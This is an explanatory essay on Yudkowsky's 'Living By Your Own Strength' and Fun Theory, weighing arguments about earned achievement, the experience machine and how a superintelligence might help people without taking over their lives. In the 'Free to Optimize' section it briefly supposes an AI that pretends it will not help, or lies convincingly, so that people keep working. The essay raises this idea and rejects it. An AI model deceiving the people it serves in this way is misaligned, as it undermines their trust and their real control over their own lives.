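# Yudkowsky's "Living By Your Own Strength" and the Value of Earned Achievement

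## What does "Living By Your Own Strength" argue?

"Living By Your Own Strength" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 December 2008. It is part of a series on what would make life worth living in a future of great power and plenty. Yudkowsky wanted people in a good future to do more for themselves than they do now, using their own abilities and tools they understand, and to grow more capable over time. Other writers who picture such a future tend to list what technology will do for people.

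Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, according to the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He posted daily for about two years on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson had founded. *Rationality: Abridged* condenses those posts into one volume. In early 2009 he helped start LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, and his older posts moved there.

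The essay followed a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, held in blog posts in November and December 2008, about how AI would develop and how fast. Yudkowsky posted "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" the next day, both about an AI that rapidly makes itself smarter. By 17 December he had moved on to the question of what people would do all day if this went well and the world contained a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task) that meant them no harm.

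### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky had been working on this problem for years and called its study Fun Theory. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether a very intelligent being would eventually run out of fun. His answer rested on problem solving. A Rubik's Cube is a deep puzzle for someone who has never seen one. Once they have worked it out, they can unscramble another for relaxation, but the best part is over. Lasting fun therefore needs a supply of new problems, and Yudkowsky argued that this supply grows as minds grow. Humans, for example, tire of puzzles that would occupy an ape for years, and have found much better ones. He also worried that people can now enjoy food without accomplishing anything first, whereas they once had to hunt or gather it. The 2008 essay extends that worry to tools and knowledge.

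The project was also meant to motivate people. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* quotes George Orwell's complaint that Christian writers could never describe a Heaven where an ordinary person actively wanted to be, and most literary utopias have the same problem. If nobody can imagine a future they would want to live in, few people will work to bring one about, and opponents of longer lifespans can always argue that longer lives would be boring. Yudkowsky uses the word "Eutopia" for a future that is actually good to live in, as opposed to one that only sounds good when first described.

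The reason that concerns AI directly is the complexity of value, the thesis that what humans value cannot be reduced to one simple quantity such as pleasure. People also want love, learning, beauty, company and challenge, and according to LessWrong, a future lacking almost any one of these would probably be very unpleasant. The standard example is "wireheading", in which people stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains for ever and do nothing else. Leaving out these other values is dangerous in a powerful AI because it is good at optimization, or steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences. If those preferences mention only pleasure, the AI will be very effective at bringing about a terrible future. An aligned AI, one that pursues what people actually value (Yudkowsky then wrote "Friendly AI"), would need to include the other values too, and Fun Theory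 is partly an attempt to write some of them down.

Yudkowsky ended the series in January 2009 with *31 Laws of Fun*, which summarizes it as advice for novelists and futurists. He tells them to imagine a typical day for someone who has lived in Utopia for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but might find it rather dull two months later. Under other laws, Utopia should offer novelty, lives that keep getting better, work that engages the senses and the body, and human company that hasn't been displaced by artificially perfect partners. Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out how to satisfy all the laws at once.

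### From bows and flutes to a surplus of power

The essay's own addition to that list starts with hunter-gatherers, who made their own bows, baskets and flutes, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, a post from a community project to reread Yudkowsky's posts one a day that includes the LessWrong wiki's summary of the argument. The people who made these things also used them, so the man who strung the bow hunted with it and whoever carved the flute played it.

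Modern people mostly don't live this way. They depend all day on objects they don't understand and couldn't make. Few smartphone owners, for example, could build a smartphone. Yudkowsky sees this dependence as part of their estrangement from the conditions in which human minds evolved. Keil, in *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box. Is There a Cost?*, illustrates what has been lost with Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, in which a mechanic from a nineteenth-century arms factory wakes up in the year 528 and easily builds guns and bicycles.

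Yudkowsky applies the same argument to knowledge as to tools. He thinks it is much less fun to read something in a book than to discover it yourself. His Rubik's Cube example suggests why. Someone who looks up the solution can solve every cube from then on, but has lost the one experience that made the cube worth picking up. A related law in *31 Laws of Fun* is that telling people truths they have not yet worked out does not always help them.

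Yudkowsky grants that modern civilization, as it stands, could not do without specialization, and he does not attack it here. In *Was agriculture a mistake?*, Yudkowsky (2002) had already considered whether farming was worth it, a question he credits to Jared Diamond, and answered that for him it was, because he liked knowing things. In a message of May 2003, *RE: The mistake of agriculture*, he described the drawback more strongly, writing that farming had replaced work that suits human beings with labour that drains them. He still thought this was a fair exchange for being able to read Feynman's lectures on physics, and added that the dilemma was fortunately temporary.

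The argument in "Living By Your Own Strength" (2008) also depends on extreme specialization being temporary. Specialization keeps a great many people alive efficiently, but a civilization with power to spare would not need to be so efficient. Its people would not have to keep relying more and more on external things that they understand less and less, and could instead gain new strengths of their own throughout their lives.

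### The two rules

*31 Laws of Fun* turns this into two rules. Under one, the designer of a utopia should stop adding clever buttons for people to press and look for absorbing things that they can do on their own, using "their own brains, their own bodies, or tools they understand how to build." That phrase is the best definition of a person's own strength. It covers abilities that people have made part of themselves and equipment that they understand and could build. For example, a telescope can be part of an astronomer's own strength if the astronomer could grind the lenses.

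The other rule is that life in Eutopia should make its inhabitants stronger over time, and that they should seem more formidable to us than people in our world.

A society could satisfy one of these rules without the other. Villagers who threw the same pots by hand for a thousand years would be doing things for themselves, but they wouldn't be growing. People with ever more powerful implants that they had no idea how to make would look formidable, but they would still be pressing buttons. Yudkowsky wants both conditions met, which rules out the craft commune as well as the pleasure palace. His law about the senses allows for brains and bodies altered to thrive on other kinds of challenge. He was not proposing a return to the savanna, which he recommends mainly to writers whose readers are still ordinary humans.

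"Living By Your Own Strength" gives a further reason for tying power to understanding, based on a law about dangerous temptations. People who have grown strong enough to build a gun will know what happens when they pull the trigger, so they need less protection from themselves than people who were handed one.

Two earlier posts help explain what Yudkowsky means by strength. One is "Tsuyoku Naritai" (Japanese for "I want to become stronger"), a March 2007 post about how people treat their own faults, which he cites beside the rule about growing formidable. Yudkowsky observes that worshippers recite the same confession every Yom Kippur, and that nothing in the ritual is about having fewer faults to confess the next year. He saw a similar habit in people who cheerfully admit that everyone is biased and then carry on as before. Someone who wants to become stronger admits a fault in order to get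 rid of it. Applied to Eutopia, the idea is that people could be well looked after there while staying exactly as they are, and that someone who wanted to become stronger would find such a place confining.

In "Truly Part of You", from November 2007, Yudkowsky tests knowledge by asking whether you could regenerate it if someone deleted it from your mind. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if every proof were deleted. If the theorem were deleted too, he would first have to notice that there was something to prove, so deeper deletions make the test stricter. Knowledge that passes has its source inside the person, who can repair it, extend it and notice when it stops applying, while knowledge that fails is closer to a password. The requirement that people understand how to build their tools looks like the same test applied to bicycles instead of theorems.

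The summary of the essay and the two rules are about tools and specialization, and neither mentions a superintelligent helper. A civilization could go wrong in the way Yudkowsky describes without any AI. "Free to Optimize" discusses what a benevolent superintelligence should refrain from doing. Yudkowsky posted it eleven days later, on 2 January 2009, according to the dates riceissa compiled in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, and *Original Sequences*, a reading order for the posts, puts it directly after "Living By Your Own Strength".

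### Objections

The essay drew modest attention. On GreaterWrong it has 49 points (the site's tally of votes) and 32 comments, while "High Challenge", which Yudkowsky had posted three days earlier on why difficulty can improve a life, has 76 of each. But the readers who returned to "Living By Your Own Strength" in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength* raised objections that deserve an answer.

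One reader doubted that our ancestors ever lived by their own strength, given how they divided labour between men, women, children and slaves. Most foraging bands probably had no slaves, but a hunter who ate what his wife had gathered was still relying on someone else's skill. Anthropological research adds to the doubt. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 highly skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps of the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania. The bow makers had to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot, such as whether a stronger pull would make the arrow faster, slower or neither. The study bore on a dispute over whether people can pass on and improve a technology without knowing why it works, and apparently they can.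 The Hadza hunt large game with excellent bows, and Becoming Human reports that they do so without a causal understanding of some aspects of the mechanics.

Foragers did not discover most of what they knew, either. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich estimate in *The cultural evolution of technology* that an instruction manual for Inuit technology would fill hundreds of pages, with companion volumes of similar length on natural history, social rules, language and stories. They ask whether their reader could acquire all that knowledge alone. The reader plainly could not, and Inuit children did not have to.

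So the essay idealizes the past. Unlike smartphone owners, who can't make their phones, the Hadza could make their bows, but they inherited the design and only partly understood it. Many of them would fail the standard of "Truly Part of You" on their own bows. Yudkowsky's conclusion can still be a good idea even if nobody has ever lived that way, because it is about what a rich civilization could make possible. But the standard is new, so nobody can defend it as something humanity once had and lost.

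Another reader objected that specialists achieve more together. A team of them will solve a crime faster than one detective who insists on doing everything, and most people would rather buy a well-made tool than make a bad one. This is correct about output, and Yudkowsky concedes it for the present, but he claims that output stops being the thing to maximize once there is plenty. Part of the objection still applies then. Time spent learning to build a violin is time not spent learning to play it, and a violinist who never builds one may still be formidable. Working in a team is also a pleasure that a good future should keep. However, *31 Laws of Fun* points out that when everyone competes with six billion others, very few people get to be the best at any specialty, so specialization on a world scale is most satisfying for the handful at the top.

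The remaining difficulty is that tastes differ. A third reader protested that some people find discovery and reading equally awful, and that clever people forget this because they mostly know one another. Tastes vary widely even on LessWrong, as the comments on another post there, *Should you make stone tools?*, show. One commenter bought ten pounds of obsidian because of the post, though he guessed that proficiency would take a few hundred hours and that he would probably not stick with it. Another absolutely hates working by hand. A few comments prove little about people in general, but one such person is enough to make the essay's claim false as a universal rule.

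The obvious compromise is to let people knap flint if they enjoy it and press buttons if they don't. Yudkowsky replies with a law about harmful options, which holds that a challenge feels less real when an easy way around it is always available, even to someone who steadfastly refuses to take it. He may be right about many people, but this is an awkward reply to the commenter who hates working by hand and would have to give up convenience so that other people's hobbies felt serious.

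The defensible version of the claim is more modest than the picture of the forager with the home-made bow. Once survival no longer depends on efficiency, a civilization has little excuse for arranging life so that people understand less and less of what they rely on. It should give them the time and means to understand it, and most who take the chance should end up able to do more than they could before. They need not make everything they use or discover everything they know, and they can keep their specialties and colleagues.

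## Why would an achievement be worth more for being earned?

Yudkowsky had already given his main reasons in "High Challenge". He starts from the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games instead. But games also contain tasks that take effort, so somebody will presumably write a program that takes over when a player gets stuck or bored. One programmer would then be making the game harder while another made it easier, which seems wasteful. If people play to collect gold and experience points, an easier game gives them more gold per hour, and the easiest possible game would just display "YOU WIN" forever.

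Treating the gold as the reason for playing is a mistake. Yudkowsky separates goals that are good to pursue from goals that are only good to satisfy, and he describes the difference using 3D and 4D valuations. A 3D valuation ranks states of the world at a single moment, so nothing is left to do once the world has the desired property. A 4D valuation ranks stretches of history, so it can take into account how people spend their time as well as where they end up. He thinks a very long life needs 4D goals.

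Yudkowsky doesn't think the pursuit always matters more. Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers her a finished cure for thirty dollars. She should take it, because patients need the cure whoever finds it, and the suffering of even one of them outweighs any fun she might have had in solving the problem herself. A race is different because nobody needs a particular runner to finish first, so a win gained by pressing a button would be worth nothing.

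Yudkowsky says a race is worth running only if the other runners are real and no outside intelligence has picked the winner, though he isn't worried about physical determinism. The runner must use her own skill and willpower, and someone must experience the race, which rules out a mindless simulation. He sums this up as true effort, true victory and true experience.

The argument has two premises. The first is that people can reasonably value things outside their own minds. For example, someone may care whether the person they love is human or a lifelike chatbot with no feelings, even if they could never tell the difference. The second is that people can value their own activities in the same way. If both are true, a rigged race is worse for the winner than a real one, even if she never finds out it was rigged. Yudkowsky's support for the second premise is fairly thin. He does not want to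 become a "happy blob" and thinks that not wanting to is justification enough, but this won't persuade a reader who would like to become one.

A commenter objected that memories are physically part of the present, so a 3D valuation that includes them already captures whatever was good about the past. But someone could have detailed memories of a race that never happened. This raises the question of whether having those memories would be as good as having run the race, which is close to a question philosophers had been arguing about since the 1970s.

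### The experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate people's brains to give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose their next two years of experiences from a large library, and while in the tank they believe that it is all really happening. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He argued that people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but somebody who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. Some also want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings could build.

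Nozick then imagined other machines to make up for what this one lacks. A transformation machine gives its users any character they want, and a result machine produces in the world any result that they would have produced. The result machine is the hard case for anyone who thinks that achievements should be earned, because its owner gets an actual bridge or an actual novel. Nozick still found such machines disturbing, because he thought they live people's lives for them. But Yudkowsky's alien with the cure for cancer is a result machine too, and a decent person would use it. If people should sometimes refuse a result machine, it must be because some results are worth little to them unless they achieve them themselves.

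Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes, can accept much of this. If people enjoy difficult things more than easy ones, a hedonist will want them to have difficult things, and will dislike the "YOU WIN" screen as much as Yudkowsky does. Hedonists disagree with him about cases like the rigged race, where someone feels they have earned a win but hasn't. They also have to explain away people's reluctance to enter the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes an attempt by Silverstein, who argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. His argument requires unconscious motives that nobody has shown to exist, since people who refuse the machine appear to be giving up pleasure knowingly.

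The experiments are a more serious problem for Nozick. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the set-up. Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling people they were already in a machine and asking whether they would like to leave. In one version, only three of 24 chose reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of the intuition in favour of reality to risk aversion and to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

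The result of three out of 24 comes from a small sample, and life outside the machine was worse in that version. Weijers also reports Smith's criticism that De Brigard's scenarios treated relationships differently from Nozick's, which may have exaggerated the bias. Weijers tried to address the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55% of respondents recommended the machine. In an earlier run of the survey, about 48% thought that Boris should connect when the scenario left out the even split in his past, and 60% when it included it. This twelve-point difference gives a rough idea of how much the status quo matters when people choose for a stranger, and the effect may well be larger when they choose for themselves.

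Weijers concluded that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences count. This seems right, since the thought experiment no longer refutes hedonism by itself, but a roughly even split doesn't support hedonism much either. However, none of these surveys included the result machine. They tested whether people want contact with reality, and someone could care a great deal about living in the real world without minding who does the work there, so the case for earning things needs an argument about achievement in particular.

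### What makes something an achievement

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory from her book *Achievement*. An achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product needn't be worth anything. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, but the first ascent was a great achievement, and reaching the summit by helicopter hardly counts as one. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes flukes. If an archer shoots badly and a gust of wind carries the arrow into the bull's-eye, the archer deserves little credit. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin.

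Bradford explains the value of achievements through perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle. Perfectionists hold that people flourish by exercising characteristically human capacities such as reason, and Bradford adds the will to the list. Difficult activities exercise the will and competent ones exercise reason, so an achievement is good for the achiever whatever it produces. A result machine would remove that exercise, and most of the value with it. Someone who thinks our capacities matter only for what they get us will reject this premise. Perfectionism is attractive because it gives a single explanation of why several things people already value, such as knowledge and friendship, are good.

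Bradford's theory also supports Yudkowsky's rule that people in a good future should grow stronger. She points out that learning to drive is an achievement, but driving on an ordinary day years later is not. So people who have mastered everything around them and face nothing harder will stop achieving anything.

The obvious worry is that a lot of difficulty is worthless. Washing clothes with a basin and washboard is hard work, and almost nobody has reason to take it up. Bradford replies that people do bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and that hobbies are a good guide to what people find worthwhile for its own sake. She adds that most of us shouldn't wash clothes by hand because we have more valuable achievements to pursue. That is a good answer for busy people, but a weaker one in Eutopia, where people might have centuries to spare and so have time for hand-washing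 too. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) attributes the problem to Bradford's emphasis on the will, and proposes that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. Scrubbing shirts all day would then rate poorly as an achievement, because it exercises so few of them.

Another objection is that nobody's strength is wholly their own. Yudkowsky raises it himself in "High Challenge", noting that runners didn't design their leg muscles and that a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between the cars' designers. A reader answered that the designers didn't design their own brains either. If people could redesign their brains, they might all end up identical, which would make contests dull, or they might keep and enlarge the advantages they started with. Measuring effort instead would not help, because people are born with unequal willpower.

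Yudkowsky replied that he had written "purer" and not "pure". Nobody can make themselves from nothing, but a runner who had designed her own legs would be relying less on strength she doesn't understand. The reply is fair because people can earn things to a greater or lesser degree. However, plenty of people would rather watch a footrace than a contest of robot cars, so they must admire something besides authorship. Bradford's account handles this more easily because she measures difficulty by what a particular person finds hard. A woman born with strong legs has an easier climb, so reaching the top is less of an achievement for her, whoever designed her legs.

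### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that if nothing difficult needed doing any more, people would spend their time playing games, and that this was the best thing they could do. In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka defends the more modest claim that playing games is one good thing among others.

Suits defined a game by three features. It has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, so golfers may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. And the players accept those rules in order to play. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. One character in Suits's utopia could order a house telepathically but builds it by carpentry, because carpentry takes more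 skill.

Hurka agrees with Bradford that difficulty is good, but he thinks this is because a goal gains value from the other goals that someone achieves on the way to it. Suppose someone reaches a main goal through two intermediate goals, each of which depended on two smaller ones. Each goal is worth one unit, plus one more for each goal beneath it, so the main goal is worth 7, the intermediate goals 3 each and the smaller ones 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth only 7, and the same main goal reached by pressing a button might be worth 1. A player who reached all six lower goals and then lost would have 10 instead of 17, which is one way to make sense of Yudkowsky's demand for true victory.

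The numbers are only illustrative, but the model handles the washboard case better than Bradford does. Hurka suggests giving little credit for subordinate goals that are all of the same repetitive kind, as they are in washing shirts by hand. He also finds a further value in what amateurs do. If difficulty is good, so is loving it for its own sake, and people who play for fun are doing something difficult and loving the difficulty.

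Tasioulas replies that the main good in a game is play itself, not achievement. C. Thi Nguyen finds much of the value of games in the aesthetic experiences that striving offers. In a later symposium on Nguyen's book, Hurka grants that these experiences have worth but doubts that they explain as much of that value as difficult achievement does. If Tasioulas is right, a utopia full of easy, cheerful games would be missing less than Hurka thinks.

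### Chosen and needed challenges

Hurka thinks games are a lesser good than equally difficult work that somebody needs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends their life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of those efforts, that makes the person's own life better, as well as benefiting the Venetians. For the same reason, he thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. People in Suits's utopia could still farm or practice medicine, but if pressing a button would have fed and cured everyone anyway, their work would lack the value of actually feeding and curing people. Yudkowsky has a similar doubt about computer games, which he calls "synthetic work".

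According to Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, defenders of automation commonly reply that people can find the benefits of work in other, better activities. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, is less hopeful and counts himself among those who dread the prospect of automation.

The longest treatment of the problem is Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). Reviewing the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which there are no jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which there is no practical reason to do anything. Bostrom thinks that a culture of leisure could cope with the loss of jobs. Deep redundancy is worse because even the things people do to improve themselves, such as exercise and study, would have no use. Nanobots would condition their bodies while they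 slept, and an AI could edit new skills into their brains. Bostrom's remedy is "artificial purpose", meaning tasks that an AI designs to engage people's abilities.

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes how Bostrom's answers change as the reader gets stricter about what counts as cheating. People who want drama and a chance of failure can climb Everest. A machine could put them on the summit, but climbers can already hire a helicopter, and that doesn't spoil the climb. People who want to make a difference to somebody are harder to satisfy, but another person could give them a reason to climb by pledging to be sad unless they do. Alexander finds this gimmicky, though he allows that playing in a tournament your community cares about is a more natural version. For those who reject that too, Bostrom suggests religious ritual and honouring one's ancestors, as when your grandmother hoped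 her descendants would remember her and a robot can't do it for you.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training regimens exactly how much they would lift in two years, whoever missed the fewest sessions would win. If everyone had robot bodies, the richest competitor would win. His favorite idea in the book is a passing suggestion of zones without utopia, where no machine will rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse. He also asks what should happen when the dying climber changes her mind and begs for help.

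Calum Chace rejects the premise because solving a problem has always revealed several more, and he expects this to continue. He may be right for a long time, but new problems help only if people solve them, and Bostrom is asking about a world in which machines solve problems better than people do.

Hammerton reports that Bostrom concedes a point to Thaddeus Metz, whose theory of meaning in life requires people to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good things around us could also give a life meaning, and that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh these goods against each other.

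So chosen challenges can supply difficulty, skill and the love of both, which is most of what Bradford and Hurka value in achievement. They can't give you the knowledge that something important would have gone undone without you, except in personal matters like the grandmother's wish. This is a loss, but the cancer case shows why people should accept it. Work is needed only while the problem it addresses remains, and nobody should stay ill so that a doctor can feel useful. Hurka similarly says that the best possible world would lack compassion, because nobody there would be in pain.

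### Discovering what somebody already knows

Discovery is a harder case because part of its appeal seems to come from being first. In *Joy in Discovery*, Yudkowsky (2008) retells a story about one of the first physicists to realize that stars burn by fusion. When his girlfriend said the stars were beautiful, he told her that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone. Yudkowsky doesn't object to the physicist's euphoria, but he asks why the discovery should be worth less if somebody else already knew.

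Yudkowsky considers several explanations. The most charitable is that people only struggle with a problem for months if they can't look up the answer, and that the struggle gives them an understanding they couldn't get from being told. Or they may value the answer more because they suffered more for it, as students value a fraternity more after a harsh initiation. The least flattering explanation is status. If the joy of discovery depends on being first, only one person per civilization can have it for each truth, and Isaac Newton used up a large share of the fun in physics.

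Yudkowsky thinks this is absurd. Modern physics suggests a universe so large that someone has probably already answered any question that has an answer, so almost no one could have a joy that required being first anywhere. He concludes that mystery is personal, and that if you don't know how your brain closes your fist, you are as ignorant of it as a hunter-gatherer was. But the value of telling your civilization something it didn't know does run out. Hurka's distinction applies here too, because a student who works out a known theorem gets the difficulty and the understanding but doesn't give anyone else a new theorem.

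Even someone who knows the answer can still enjoy working it out. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, define novelty relative to a single mind, so a fact is new to you if you have never worked it out before, even if others have. They also include "process fun", the enjoyment of a new route to something familiar. For example, Leonhard Euler knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and some 2,000 years after Euclid he found a different one.

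One commenter on *Joy in Discovery* noticed a gap in Yudkowsky's argument: unlike a distant alien, a neighbour who knows the answer can tell you. Another had stopped enjoying adventure games once the solutions were online. He used to spend weeks on a puzzle, but now he couldn't help looking up the answer when he got frustrated, and he lost the pleasure of solving it. A machine that knew everything and answered at once would create the same temptation with every question. But the remedy can't be to hide the answers from everybody. A third commenter mostly wanted to stop feeling confused, and would gladly have read in a textbook what other people had worked out.

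## How could a superintelligence help people without taking over their lives?

A machine that answers every question at once is one example of a wider problem that Yudkowsky discusses in *Free to Optimize*. Helping someone means steering their future roughly where they would have steered it themselves. Human helpers overlook a lot, so people still have plenty to do for themselves, but a superintelligence might overlook nothing and leave them little to do.

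Yudkowsky warns that help can be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on what the person chooses, or so reliable that people stop trying even where trying would still make a difference. He compares the second case to children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still have things to do but may not have much reason to do them. This happens to some overhelped children, but not all.

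People may stop trying if they believe help will come, so an AI could pretend that it wouldn't help and then step in when things went badly. Yudkowsky remarks that this trick didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve. A superintelligence might lie convincingly enough to keep people working, but the outcome still wouldn't depend on their work. As with the experience machine, people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky answered that they could, because by "fun" he means what is worth having, not a kind of brain state.

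### The million dollars

Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest. If it had forecast that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Your work therefore made no difference to the total, although on one view you made 99.975% of the money yourself.

A different AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do, and you finish with $1,999,750. Yudkowsky concludes that this AI helped you more but constrained you less, because every dollar you earned increased your total by a dollar.

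Let *e* be your earnings and *W* your final wealth. With the AI that tops you up, *W*(*e*) = $1,000,000 for every *e* up to that sum. With the unconditional gift, *W*(*e*) = $1,000,000 + *e*. Another AI aims to leave you with exactly $1,999,750 and makes up whatever is missing, so *W*(*e*) = $1,999,750 for every *e* up to that total.

| You earn | AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | AI that gives $1,000,000 regardless | AI that aims at exactly $1,999,750 |
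|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

Suppose you earn $999,750. An AI that gives you $250 unconditionally and an AI that tops you up to exactly a million dollars both leave you with a million. But your work made a difference of $999,750 with the first AI and none with the second, which would have brought you to a million anyway.

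This way of counting assumes that the AI's forecast changes along with your decision. Yudkowsky treats prediction the same way in Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty according to what it expects the player to choose. If we instead hold the gift fixed and change only what you do after the topping-up AI has left, slacking off would leave you with $250, so your wealth is *e* + $250 and depends completely on your work. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's Problem, but the example doesn't depend on resolving it. If an AI topped people up every year, they would soon learn from experience, without any theory of prediction, that slacking didn't reduce their wealth.

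The example is a problem for the natural way of specifying an AI's goals, which is to describe the outcomes we want and let the AI find a way to reach them. The two AIs in the bottom row of the table do the same thing with the same result, but Yudkowsky prefers one because of how it reached its decision. He would accept the $250 from an AI that had arrived at the same figure by predicting his life in less detail. He admits that this preference makes the AI's job harder. He thinks it is still legitimate when we value how we get a result as well as the result itself, but it would make no sense for something like a cure for cancer.

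Some commenters thought he had made this more complicated than necessary. One suggested ignoring the AI's reasoning and looking only at what it would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another refined this by asking whether the difference in outcomes is proportional to the difference in what you did. In the example, this means looking at the slope of *W*, which is 1 for the unconditional gift and 0 for the other two AIs up to their targets. This seems like an improvement, because engineers could test an AI on hypothetical people who work different amounts without interpreting its thoughts. But as a third commenter observed, a different decision would have had different causes, so somebody must still choose which parts of the past to change when imagining it.

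Another commenter pointed out that even the topping-up AI leaves you a real choice between earning your riches and being idle and rich. That is true, and someone who loves their work would carry on, but love of the work would be their only reason for doing so.

### Stable rules

Yudkowsky's own solution comes from the law. He learned that a major reason courts follow precedent is to make their rulings predictable. He had assumed they did it out of respect for the past, which he thought foolish because later judges should know more. Predictable rulings let people sign contracts and make plans, so the law gives them an environment in which to improve their own futures.

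A superintelligence could give people a world with improved rules and then leave individual lives alone. People already live this way under the laws of nature. They know that gravity has no exceptions, so instead of praying to it to spare their airplanes, they learn how it works and build better ones. The improved rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. Yudkowsky offers this idea only as a lower bound, meaning that any alternative should be at least as good.

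One reader compared the proposal to state aid. He would rather receive a fixed sum per week for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide how much he deserved, or whether a cheque would make him lazy. Another suggested an unconditional income for everybody, which, like the $1,000,000 + *e* gift, adds the same amount whatever a person earns. A benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar earned cancels the gain from earning, as the topping-up AI does, and economists have long worried about its effect on work.

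The best objection in the comments is that the rules might be too complicated. Gravity is simple, but a rule such as "no accident may cripple anyone" depends on concepts like accident and injury, which have no simple physical definition. Enforcing it might take something like a mind, and people would then be living under an alien intelligence they couldn't predict. The commenter thought it might be better for the system to seem like a person, because human brains are built to reason about people.

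Yudkowsky replied that "simple" here means simple to us. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but we find it easier to predict because we think in a similar way. People need to be able to understand the rules, but not the process that produces them, and an AI that understood people could make understandable rules a design requirement. He conceded that existing law falls far short of this, and proposed that one person should be able to read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

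Other readers doubted that even this was possible. Law that ordinary people can understand is often ambiguous, so someone has to decide the unclear cases. One commenter thought a decent tax code would fit on about a page, and others replied that one popular tax credit alone takes several. A superintelligence would presumably write better statutes than Congress, but it would face the same trade-off between simplicity and precision. Simple rules can work in the parts of life where approximate fairness is enough, but the rest will probably require judgment.

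### Overshadowing and unwanted offers

Fair rules might not be enough if superior minds live under them too. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and cities. When people there want something, a Mind provides it instead of telling them to work it out. They live for about four hundred years without getting any smarter. The Culture justifies its comfortable life by helping other civilizations, but the Minds could do that faster without any people.

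He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan hardly needs them. Nobody has rigged their choices, and they may fight as well as they can, but they are still minor characters in their own adventure. Yudkowsky thinks most people would rather have the Culture's wealth and long lives without the Minds. He suggests either keeping superintelligences off the human playing field or giving people different emotions, so they don't mind being unnecessary. The powerful AI that looks after the world should have no experiences of its own, if possible, and humans could grow into Minds themselves at a pace that is good for them.

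A commenter objected to that last idea because, among six billion people, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible and will soon overshadow everyone else. Stopping that person because the others aren't ready would be strange in a future that is supposed to make people stronger.

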